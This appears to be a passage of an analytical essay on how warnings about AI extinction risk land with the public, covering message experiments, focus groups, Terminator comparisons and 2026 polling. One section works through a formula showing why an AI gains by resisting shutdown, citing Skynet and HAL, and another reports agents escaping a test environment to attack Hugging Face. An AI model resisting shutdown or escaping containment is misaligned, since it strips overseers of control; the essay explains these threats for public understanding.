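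A forum post, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), uses their paper to argue that campaigners should not open with extinction. It also cites a Seismic Foundation survey as showing that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, despite more talk of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues, who draw on the same foundation's research, report that this concern held steady at around 60%. Even if concern did fall, the trend cannot show that the warnings caused it, because people were also getting used to chatbots in those years. The post concedes that the campaign group ControlAI, with a team of three, used extinction to win over more than a hundred British parliamentarians. A message that does badly with the public can still persuade legislators, who may have an hour to listen and the power to act on what they hear.

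Trippenbach and colleagues take existential risk seriously themselves. They hope that anger over jobs and children will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability laws that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They acknowledge that the anger might produce only superficial measures such as age limits on chatbots. Their message test measured what people found compelling but not what laws they would accept afterwards, so it cannot show which outcome is more likely.

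### Three explanations for the low ranking

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why people resist warnings of extinction. They acknowledge having no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to warnings about AI, though other research allows a partial check.

One reason is that people avoid thinking about their own deaths. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and cling to their existing worldview. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that most people will dismiss a message as stark as the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

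Messages in 89 of the 248 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues analyzed explicitly mentioned death. They tested three predictions from terror management theory about when such messages should do better or worse, and found support for none of them. Messages that mentioned death had a smaller average effect on the same day (0.16) than other messages (0.34). Tannenbaum and colleagues counted two results as different only if their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap, and these overlap slightly. An ordinary test is less strict and would probably have found a significant difference. The messages also differed in topic, so something other than death may explain the gap. Mentioning death may weaken a message, but the average effect was still positive, which does not fit the claim that most people will reject such messages.

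The second reason is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. People who underestimate AI's progress will find a scenario set a few years from now absurd. The bias is well established, but it can explain only part of the resistance. Menon and Zhang gave people a date, so no one had to work out the growth, but most still did not change their minds. They may have distrusted the experts or thought their own jobs were special.

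The third reason is the self-reference effect. People remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to their own lives. A parent can easily imagine losing a child but has no experience of an AI takeover. A 1965 experiment in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection fits this idea. Threats to the listener's family had a large positive effect on men's attitudes (0.84), threats to the nation had almost none (0.01), and threats to the listener himself had a negative effect (−0.52). Each comparison included fewer than 30 men, so the numbers are rough.

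*The As-If Machine* (2026), a newer study, tries to overcome the problem with a system that helps people write a story, with suggestions from an AI, about how a distant policy risk would affect their own lives. In the experiments, these personal stories made such risks feel closer. But each experiment compared the system with only one standard story, and making a risk feel closer does not necessarily change anyone's politics. According to the paper, a story about one person may also leave attitudes towards the wider system unchanged, and adding specific detail does not always make a story more credible.

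Self-reference is the best supported of the three explanations. It leaves campaigners free to talk about extinction, but suggests that they should describe the danger through people and places the audience knows. Trippenbach and colleagues make a similar point about *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that did influence public opinion. They argue that it worked because many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

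### A real incident in place of a prediction

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups held in late July and again in August 2026. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women turned dials to register their reactions as they listened to scripts about AI risk.

The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the August round, the full story emerged of how OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the attack. Most participants had never heard of it and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering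 in July now seemed plausible, and Engagious calls the persuasive effect sizable.

This suggests a way around the suspicion that company leaders warn of danger in order to advertise their products. Someone who distrusts Amodei can still believe that an attack took place. It also gives some support to Amodei's view that speakers should tie their claims to evidence.

The rounds are only loosely comparable, however, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It admitted that the risks sound like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Either change could have made the audience more receptive. Focus groups are also small, and no group served as a control.

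Engagious recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moving to the Hugging Face attack, future catastrophes and finally specific laws. Its researchers had expected that present harms would need to come first, and they wrote the script in that order. They do not report testing the opposite order, so nobody knows whether a speaker who opened with extinction would have done worse.

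The most important result for policy came from the July round, in which participants supported all six proposed measures, including government testing, incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If the wider public is similar, campaigners could win support for these measures without convincing anyone that AI might kill everyone. That would help people who want moderate safety laws, but it wouldn't help MIRI much, because MIRI wants a worldwide halt. A halt would cost far more than incident reporting, and voters probably wouldn't accept it unless they feared a catastrophe.

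Conservatives were also more willing to accept specific measures than "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them. Both groups doubted that the remedy would work, which is the kind of doubt Bigsby and Albarracín found most worth addressing.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

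According to the distraction hypothesis, people who hear about extinction will become less concerned about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, filing their predictions before collecting the data.

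Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about existential risks, one about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and one about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

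As one would expect, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk, by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31, but it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The distraction hypothesis concerns what the same headlines did to ratings of present harms:

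| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | p-value after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
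| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and testing that many at this threshold would produce three or four false positives by chance alone.

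Distraction would lower the ratings, but six of the seven changes are increases, including the only one that is clearly significant. The exception is the impact rating in the second experiment, which fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed significance. Perhaps bias and misinformation look less serious beside the end of humanity. But the fall did not recur in the larger third experiment. Judging by the uncorrected p-value that Hoes and Gilardi report, that experiment is consistent with a drop of at most about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, so a large effect of this kind is unlikely.

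The experiments don't fully test whether attention to one danger distracts people from another. Participants rated each risk separately and could give them all high ratings. But attention is limited, and a reader who rates both dangers as serious may still have time to write to a legislator about only one. Participants also saw a handful of headlines once, whereas critics worry about months of news coverage.

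Even if individuals aren't distracted, institutions could be, as Richards and colleagues fear, because editors have limited space on the front page and foundations have limited budgets. Hoes and Gilardi surveyed individuals, so they could not detect this.

Experiments cannot easily test whether warnings about extreme dangers lead governments to neglect other harms, so the evidence comes from what institutions did after the warnings of spring 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. The next month, three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The British organisers explained that other national and international bodies were already handling those harms. The summit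 supports critics of the warnings better than the order does, but a summit on one kind of danger does not prove that governments neglected the others.

Funding for work on AI's present harms also continued. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant was $570,000 over five years, so the annual amount roughly quadrupled. The foundation also gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harms of current AI, $1.1 million over two years, after giving it $1 million over three years in 2021. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

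These figures rule out a sudden collapse in support, but they can't show what would have happened without the extinction warnings. Interest in every aspect of AI was rising after the release of ChatGPT, and without the warnings the foundations might have given even more. They might also have given less, if some increased their grants because they thought extinction was getting too much attention.

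## Comparing AI risk to The Terminator

People who warn that AI could kill everyone are often asked, "Like in *The Terminator*?" In James Cameron's 1984 film and its sequels, an American defence AI called Skynet starts a nuclear war and builds robots to kill the survivors. Many AI safety advocates answer no because they fear the comparison makes a real danger sound silly, while others think the honest answer is yes.

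The political scientist Daniel Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, thinks the comparison is hard to avoid. People judge an unfamiliar problem by the examples that come to mind most easily, and history offers few examples of a new technology threatening to end the world. Experts use fiction too. Ian Hogarth, who co-writes an annual report on the state of AI, brought up *Jurassic Park* when he warned about "God-like AI" in the Financial Times. The Terminator comparison was still in use in 2026, when CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a notice titled *Can the Military Prevent AI From Going Full Terminator?*, taking the title from an interview in New York Magazine.

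### Why many advocates say no

In March 2021 Matt Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* on the policy podcast The Weeds and asked Kelsey Piper, a journalist who writes about AI risk, whether it was "for real". Piper said the danger doesn't look much like the films. She thought the films had damaged work on the problem, because people picture robots that "develop a deep loathing for humanity", find this ridiculous and dismiss the subject. She preferred to compare AI to the cigarette company Philip Morris, presumably because the company could sell people something deadly without hating them.

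Eliezer Yudkowsky told the podcaster Sam Harris in 2018 that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article about AI risk. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute makes the same complaint about early coverage of the institute's work. She points out that actual AI systems have "no malevolence".

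Yudkowsky's more basic objection is to what he calls "generalizing from fictional evidence". People who bring up the AI-caused nuclear war in *The Terminator* know that the film is fiction, but they reason from it as if it were history. A forecaster can spread probability over many possible futures, while a storyteller has to pick one and fill it with detail. Suppose a film's future depends on ten yes-or-no details, such as whether the AI has robot bodies and whether it controls nuclear weapons. Those details allow 1,024 different futures (2¹⁰), and the film shows one. Anyone who starts by asking whether that future will happen hasn't explained why it deserves more attention than the other 1,023.

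Yudkowsky thinks this also skews the conversation that follows. People who begin with robot armies ask who would win the war instead of considering the other kinds of AI that developers could build, or what anyone could do beforehand.

He is right that a film is no evidence that AI will turn on people. But it is no evidence against the danger either, so someone who dismisses a warning because it resembles a film is also treating fiction as evidence. His objection doesn't rule out using a film to explain a claim that rests on other evidence.

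### Skynet's motive and the case for saying yes

The pseudonymous writer skluug replied to Piper's interview in a 2022 Effective Altruism Forum post, *AI Risk is Like Terminator; Stop Saying It's Not*. Skluug argues that the films and the real concern both rest on the premises that people may create AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. Screenwriters find rogue AI plausible for the same reasons that researchers do.

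Piper and Harris both object that real AI wouldn't hate people, but skluug points out that Skynet doesn't hate them either. In the first film, a soldier from the future explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat". In the second, Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fights back. According to skluug, critics may be thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine gives an impassioned speech comparing humanity to a plague.

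Researchers call this kind of motive instrumental convergence. It means that systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with almost anything. Suppose a system has a chance *p* of reaching its goal if it keeps running, a smaller chance *q* if people switch it off, and expects them to switch it off with probability *s*. If it does nothing, its chance of success is

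(1 − s) × p + s × q.

Suppose an AI system has a chance *p* of achieving its goal if it keeps running and *q* if it is shut down, and the chance that people try to shut it down is *s*. Preventing the shutdown raises its chance of success by s × (p − q). With *p* at 90%, *q* at 10% and *s* at 50%, the gain is 40 percentage points. The gain is positive for any goal the system is more likely to achieve by running, so it can have a reason to resist shutdown without hating people. The gain shrinks if resistance is likely to fail, and it disappears if developers manage to build a system that loses nothing it cares about when people switch it off.

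Skynet fits this pattern imperfectly. The lines skluug quotes show that it wants to survive, but not for what purpose, so its motive could equally be an instinct for self-preservation. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is a better example. It turns against the crew because they discuss shutting it down, which it thinks would endanger the mission.

skluug also thinks that denying the likeness confuses people. A speaker who says that AI risk is nothing like *The Terminator*, and then describes machines exterminating humanity, leaves listeners wondering whether they have misunderstood or whether the speaker is hiding something. The denial doesn't make the claim sound less crazy either, because people find the film silly largely for the reason that an AI tries to wipe everyone out.

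Trying to avoid the comparison can lead writers into errors. Dylan Matthews wrote a Vox article headlined "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." It drew on a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems seek influence. Matthews took this to mean influence over people's opinions. Christiano replied that this was a mistake, and that an AI which "controls the military" was a central example of what he meant.

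The post concedes that nobody expects time travel, and that the films show a roughly even fight because there would be no story if people had no chance. For anyone who expects superintelligence, skluug writes, "worse than Terminator" would be accurate. Some researchers also expect a slower catastrophe involving many systems.

The post's harshest charge was that rejecting the comparison for fear of sounding crazy is "fundamentally dishonest". Its author later withdrew this as "too idealistic", because whether one thing is "like" another is highly subjective. A commenter had pointed out that busy people often decide whether an idea is worth their time before hearing the argument for it. The commenter expected engineers and policy staff in particular to be put off by anything that sounded like a film.

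That fear had some basis. Drezner quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who divided the AI safety community into people with addressable concerns about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times". But by September 2026 at least one insider no longer avoided the comparison. After resigning from Anthropic, Jacob Coxon said that AI development "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator,'" according to CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026). Ten days later, in the American public radio discussion *Cineplexity*, Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026) introduced killer-AI films as feeling "more real than ever". Coxon's remark is harder to dismiss as a film fan's fantasy, since he had worked on AI at two leading companies. But he was only describing how the danger looks to him, and a hostile listener can quote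 him just as Piper feared.

### What the film gets right and wrong

| In the films | In the concern about real AI | How well they match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skynet is "a new order of intelligence" | AI may become far more capable than people | Well, though Skynet never does anything very clever |
| Skynet attacks because people threaten it | Most goals give an AI a reason to prevent people from switching it off | Well, though Skynet has no clear goal beyond survival |
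| The military connects Skynet to everything and trusts it to run the defences | An AI can do great damage only if it has, or can gain, access to important systems | Well, though private companies build the most capable AI |
| One system becomes dangerous within weeks of going online | Some researchers expect a sudden takeover by one system, others a gradual loss of control to many | Partly |
| Killer robots do the fighting | Software could do harm through computer networks or by persuading people | Badly |
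| People fight a long war and have a real chance | A superintelligence would win easily | Badly |
| A soldier and an assassin travel back in time | Nobody expects this | Not at all |

The films are therefore a better guide to why an AI might turn on people than to how. This affects which precautions an audience will favour. Someone who fears Skynet might want to ban robot soldiers and keep AI away from nuclear weapons. Both measures might be sensible, but neither would have stopped OpenAI's agents from hacking Hugging Face.

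The even fight between people and machines may be the most misleading part, because it suggests that people could start resisting after the attack and still win. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in 2002 that films rarely show humanity suddenly going extinct because it wouldn't be much fun to watch, although it may be much more probable than a heroic victory over robot warriors.

The 2022 post defended the robots as an easily pictured stand-in for whatever an AI would really do. Describing a more specific route invites an argument about whether that route is possible. One commenter had found that most people easily separate the time travel and humanoid robots from the main concern, especially when a speaker points out the differences at once. A speaker could therefore accurately say in one sentence that Skynet's reason for attacking is realistic but its robots are not.

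People who agree that the film is realistic can still draw opposite conclusions about policy. A safety campaigner wants it to make people slow down, but an official who imagines an enemy with such robots may want to build them first. *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* (Reynolds, 2023) collects references to the film by American defence officials. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States would respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" that made faster decisions, even bad ones. Reynolds also worries that the image distracts from less dramatic military uses of AI that already affect who lives and dies, such as analysing data to choose targets.

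### Whether killer-robot stories change opinions

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Their opponents say the phrase exploits science fiction to scare people. Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on these weapons, was struck by the *Terminator* films' influence on the debate and wondered whether people would fear the weapons if the films didn't exist (quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS, 2018).

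The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested the phrase "killer robots" on 1,000 Americans and described the results on the blog Duck of Minerva. For one question, half read about "autonomous weapons" and half about "killer robots". Another question compared dry military language with "lethal robots". The wording made almost no difference. Most people opposed the weapons, and nearly 40% were strongly opposed. With 500 people in each half, the survey could have missed a difference of up to about six percentage points, but it rules out a large effect. Carpenter thought the phrase had helped the campaign mainly by attracting journalists.

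Carpenter and Kevin Young then tested the influence of the fiction itself, as they explain on the politics site Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and television programmes, several about killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and half answered afterwards. If a reminder of killer robots frightens people, the group asked about films and programmes first should have opposed the weapons more.

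The reminder had no significant effect on the public as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition. Carpenter and Young call this effect strong. When they asked people to explain their fears, only a few mentioned science fiction.

One part of the finding about fans is better supported than the other. Carpenter and Young randomly chose who got the reminder, so it probably did cause the fans' stronger reaction, although with so small a group the result could easily be due to chance. But they did not randomly assign people to watch the films. People who distrust machines may enjoy stories about machines going wrong, or a third trait may explain both the distrust and the enjoyment.

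The experiment also measures only the effect of a reminder. Almost every American had already absorbed the idea of killer robots from decades of films, jokes and headlines, and the survey had no comparison group that had never heard of them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that one more mention of *The Terminator* changes few minds about weapons, but it can't show what people would think if the films did not exist, which was Scharre's question.

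Watching a whole film may have a greater effect. In an experiment by the psychologist Markus Appel and coauthors, participants who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role came away with a clearer idea of what humanoids are than those who watched a different film, though this need not have made them more afraid.

None of these experiments tested the choice that Piper faced. Researchers could test it by giving three groups the same warning about AI. One group would also be told that the risk is like *The Terminator*, another that it is nothing like the film, and the third would get no comparison. The researchers could then compare how credible and urgent each group finds the warning.

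### *The Day After* and nuclear policy

Advocates who want better stories about AI often point to *The Day After*, ABC's 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Trippenbach and colleagues, for example, credit it with influencing public opinion.

In *The Day After*, a White House memo to the presidential adviser Edwin Meese, Hopkins (1983) wrote that the film of the same name "could have a significant effect on public opinion". More than 80 million Americans watched the film on 20 November 1983.

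Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, tested the prediction with random national telephone surveys before and after the broadcast that evening. They also tracked messages to Congress, the White House, ABC and antinuclear groups. The film didn't transform views of nuclear war or defence, and no new movement followed. The only surprise was increased support for Reagan, which presidents often gain in a crisis.

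Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found larger effects because they asked about other things. They surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. Nuclear war became more salient, and people were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities. But they also felt less able to make a difference, which would be a bad sign according to research on fear appeals. Many of these changes appeared in people who hadn't watched, so the publicity probably mattered as well as the film. Other news that autumn may also have contributed.

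The claim that the film changed Reagan's policy is weaker. In *Diary Entry* (1983), Reagan wrote that the film was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". Mental Floss quotes the rest of the entry, in which he concluded that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and prevent nuclear war, which was already his position. Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) notes that his government later deployed Pershing missiles in Europe.

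Nicholas Meyer, the film's director, believes it may have helped prevent a nuclear war, according to Far Out's *The TV movie that changed the course of the Cold War*. Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated 2,692 missiles by 1991. But they signed it four years after the broadcast, and his diary entry about feeling depressed doesn't show that the film led to the treaty.

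*WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks into a military computer, has a better claim to have prompted official action. After watching it, Reagan asked his advisers whether that could really happen. /Film's *Why Ronald Reagan Was Terrified Of A Beloved '80s Movie* recounts that General John Vessey told him a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think". The film raised a specific question that experts could answer, and an engineer named Willis Ware had been worrying about it for over a decade.

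### Asteroid films and asteroid detection

skluug also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who told the 80,000 Hours podcast that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* made a splash just as asteroid detection was gaining political support. Ord calls the effort a success story, but says only that the films "coincided" with that support.

He also mentions that astronomers watched a comet hit Jupiter in 1994, four years before either film came out. That collision may have persuaded politicians that the danger was real and inspired the films too. To separate the two influences, a historian would have to compare the dates of hearings and budget requests with the films' release dates. Until someone does, Ord's recollection is weak evidence that the films persuaded politicians. Ord isn't optimistic about repeating the success with other catastrophic risks.

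### The stories people know and the ones they lack

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half of them before ChatGPT's release and half after. None studied science or engineering. Asked to imagine a terrible future with AI, many thought first of *The Terminator*, and one answered, "Like the Matrix!" One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without prompting.

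Students found good futures much harder to describe. They hoped for better healthcare or robots that did the dishes, but they had few stories to draw on. Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap".

Only six students thought science fiction entirely unrealistic, and two thought it highly realistic. Most thought it held some truth but exaggerated a great deal. Many placed its disasters 100 to 200 years away. This suggests that the comparison with *The Terminator* may reduce a warning's urgency more than its plausibility, which is a problem for anyone who expects a catastrophe within ten years. A few students reacted against the films' gloom and became more positive about AI. But the sample is small and unrepresentative, and the later group relied less on films because they had used AI themselves.

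Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*. The scholars thought the best-known stories show AI either as a miracle cure or as a menace. They saw too few stories about ordinary uses, such as care for the elderly, and about people whom the usual storytellers leave out. These are informed opinions about what the public hears, and Chubb and colleagues did not measure the stories themselves.

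The Future of Life Institute has tried to encourage happier stories about AI. It runs a contest for plausible worlds with friendly AI and helped start another for television scripts. The first winning script was a murder mystery set in a town where AI serves everyone equally. Such stories may help people decide what they want from AI, but they are less useful for explaining how AI could go wrong without a robot army, or how engineers and officials might notice the danger in time.

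## The public response to the extinction warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, several people who build AI warned within days of each other that it could kill everyone. The warnings reached thousands of times more people than any experiment on frightening messages has, so the public's reaction is a useful test of whether alarm wins support for safety measures or backfires. The results are hard to interpret, however, because people were not randomly assigned to see the warnings, as they would be in an experiment, and pollsters had rarely asked the same questions beforehand.

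### A resignation, an endorsement and an essay

Jacob Coxon was a 27-year-old researcher who worked on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from large amounts of text. When he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. According to Stanciuc, he argued that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI see the dangers but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He thought private companies should not make that decision alone.

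Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press report carried in MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reported 173 million views by 25 September. The number of people who read Coxon's argument was probably much smaller, because one user may view several posts in a thread and many users scroll past without reading.

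Evan Hubinger replied the next day that "Jacob is correct here". By 12 September Dario Amodei had published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown.

Within five days, Americans could hear Coxon's blunt warning and Amodei's more sober one. Any poll from the following weeks measured the reaction to both, so the polls cannot show which style works better.

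### What Americans told pollsters

The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% of respondents thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. About half thought the AI leaders who gave such warnings believed them, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

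Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and about half of those were "very" concerned. 52% of adults were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. Many people who worry about human survival may therefore be thinking more of terrorists or hostile governments than of the rogue AI that Coxon described.

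In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI development, and only 9% were opposed. Support this high limits how badly the warnings could have backfired. It can have fallen by at most 14 points, and even a 7-point fall would mean that 93% had supported the standards in August.

Support for stopping AI development depended on the options each poll offered. Politico's poll offered a pause or continued development, and 48% chose the pause while 31% wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Many supporters of a "pause" seem to prefer a slowdown when they can choose one, which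 is closer to Amodei's position than to MIRI's.

### Whether the warnings changed opinion

These figures show what people thought after the warnings. To show a change, a pollster has to ask the same question of the same kind of sample before and after. Comparing polls with different wording can produce almost any trend:

| Earlier poll in 2026 | Poll in September 2026 | Apparent change | Problem with the comparison |
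| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 41% were concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race (YouGov, March) | 73% were concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University) | Up 32 points | It is easier to worry that something could threaten survival than that it will end the human race |
| 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*) | 37% of adults thought the risk that AI could destroy humanity was significant or almost certain (Anadolu Agency) | Up 10 points | A risk can be significant without being likely, and the samples differ |
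| 71% thought AI was developing too fast (YouGov (2026), 9–11 May) | 64% thought so (Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 24–28 September) | Down 7 points | Two pollsters recruited and questioned their samples differently |

The comparison in the first row is not sound evidence that the warnings worked, nor is the one in the last row sound evidence that they backfired.

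Even small differences in wording can change how people answer a poll. On 10 September YouGov (2026) asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". Someone who puts the chance at 2% might reasonably call that realistic, tell another pollster that extinction is unlikely, and tell a third that they are concerned.

Quinnipiac did repeat one question from its March poll. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good than harm, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed from March. When two polls each have a margin of error of three points, the difference between them has a margin of about four points (√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2), so a comparison like this can easily miss a small shift. The question is also about daily life, and someone could become much more afraid of extinction and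 still expect a chatbot to help with their homework. The result therefore does not show that the warnings failed.

Other polling points to a rise in concern. YouGov published its survey of 18–21 September for The Economist as *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In Britain, after a week of warnings, it published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. The American midterm campaign is unlikely to explain the British result. But Britons had also heard about the summer's AI incidents, and their worry may have been growing for months.

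### Whether AI became a priority

Before September, many Americans thought AI might end humanity but did not treat it as an important political issue. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Jain reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely but did not name AI among their top two issues.

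There are ordinary explanations for this. Some of these voters may think nothing can be done, and others may expect extinction so far in the future that grocery prices matter more now. Some may have agreed that extinction was likely without thinking about it much. The warnings could raise AI's salience by changing any of these attitudes, even if they convinced nobody new that AI was dangerous.

Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works with Democrats, has the best evidence that this happened. According to Johnston, its polling suggests that AI's salience rose more in one week in September than it had in the past year. This compares the same measure over time, as the problem requires, but the size of the increase depends on how much salience had risen in the past year. If it had risen by one point over the year, a two-point rise in a week would fit Johnston's description and still leave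 AI far down most people's lists of concerns.

Other issues remained ahead of AI in October. *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026) reports that inflation, Americans' top issue for four years, had reached a new high in importance in YouGov's poll for The Economist of 2–5 October. In *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, Saad (2026) reported for Gallup on 29 October that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities. Both results are compatible with Blue Rose's, because an issue can become much more important to people without overtaking the cost of living.

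There is little evidence on whether the concern lasted. A Chapman University survey published on 20 October found that Americans feared what AI might do to politics or the economy more than they feared climate change or cyberterrorism, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). But people who fear for the economy need not fear extinction, and a high ranking in October does not show whether fear rose or fell after September. The best test would be for Quinnipiac to ask its question about human survival again in 2027. If the figure stayed near 73%, that would suggest September's concern was more than a reaction to a few weeks of news.

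### Liberals became more worried than conservatives

Dario Amodei had blamed the alarm of 2023 and 2024 for turning AI risk into a partisan issue. YouGov has asked about concern that AI will cause the end of humanity since 2023, and *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares the answers:

| | 2023 | 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liberals | 42% | 61% | Up 19 points |
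| Conservatives | 45% | 44% | Down 1 point |

Conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals in 2023, and by 2026 they were 17 points less worried. The gap opened because liberals became more worried, while conservatives hardly changed. If three years of warnings had backfired among conservatives, their concern should have fallen. However, the warnings may have frightened some conservatives and put off about as many others, which would leave the average unchanged.

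The comparison cannot show how the September warnings affected public opinion. YouGov had published it by 15 September, so the interviews may have taken place before Coxon resigned or in the week afterwards. Even if all the interviews took place afterwards, the comparison spans three years, and nobody can tell how much of the 19-point change among liberals happened in the final week.

Polls from before the resignation differ on how partisan the issue already was. In July 2026, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of independents saw AI as at least somewhat risky for society, and called AI a relatively nonpartisan issue. But in YouGov's March poll, Democrats were nine points more likely than Republicans to worry that technology would end the human race.

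Much of the disagreement probably comes from how serious a risk each poll asks about. Almost anyone can agree that AI is "somewhat" risky, so that question hides differences in how strongly people feel. The partisan gap was large when YouGov asked in September about "very serious" risks, with 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans rating AI's risks that way. The gap in Politico's poll falls in between, with 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters seeing at least a moderate risk of destruction. Landymore notes that Harris and Trump voters were about equally likely to be among the 17% who called destruction "almost certain".

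There is some evidence that the parties moved apart on the speed of AI development. In May, YouGov found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, a gap of nine points. In late September, the AP-NORC Center surveyed 2,140 adults and found a gap of 22 points, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying so. The two pollsters' overall figures are not comparable, but the gaps are somewhat more comparable because a difference in method that shifts both parties' answers equally does not change the gap. Unusually moderate Republicans in one firm's panel would change it, so the widening is only probable.

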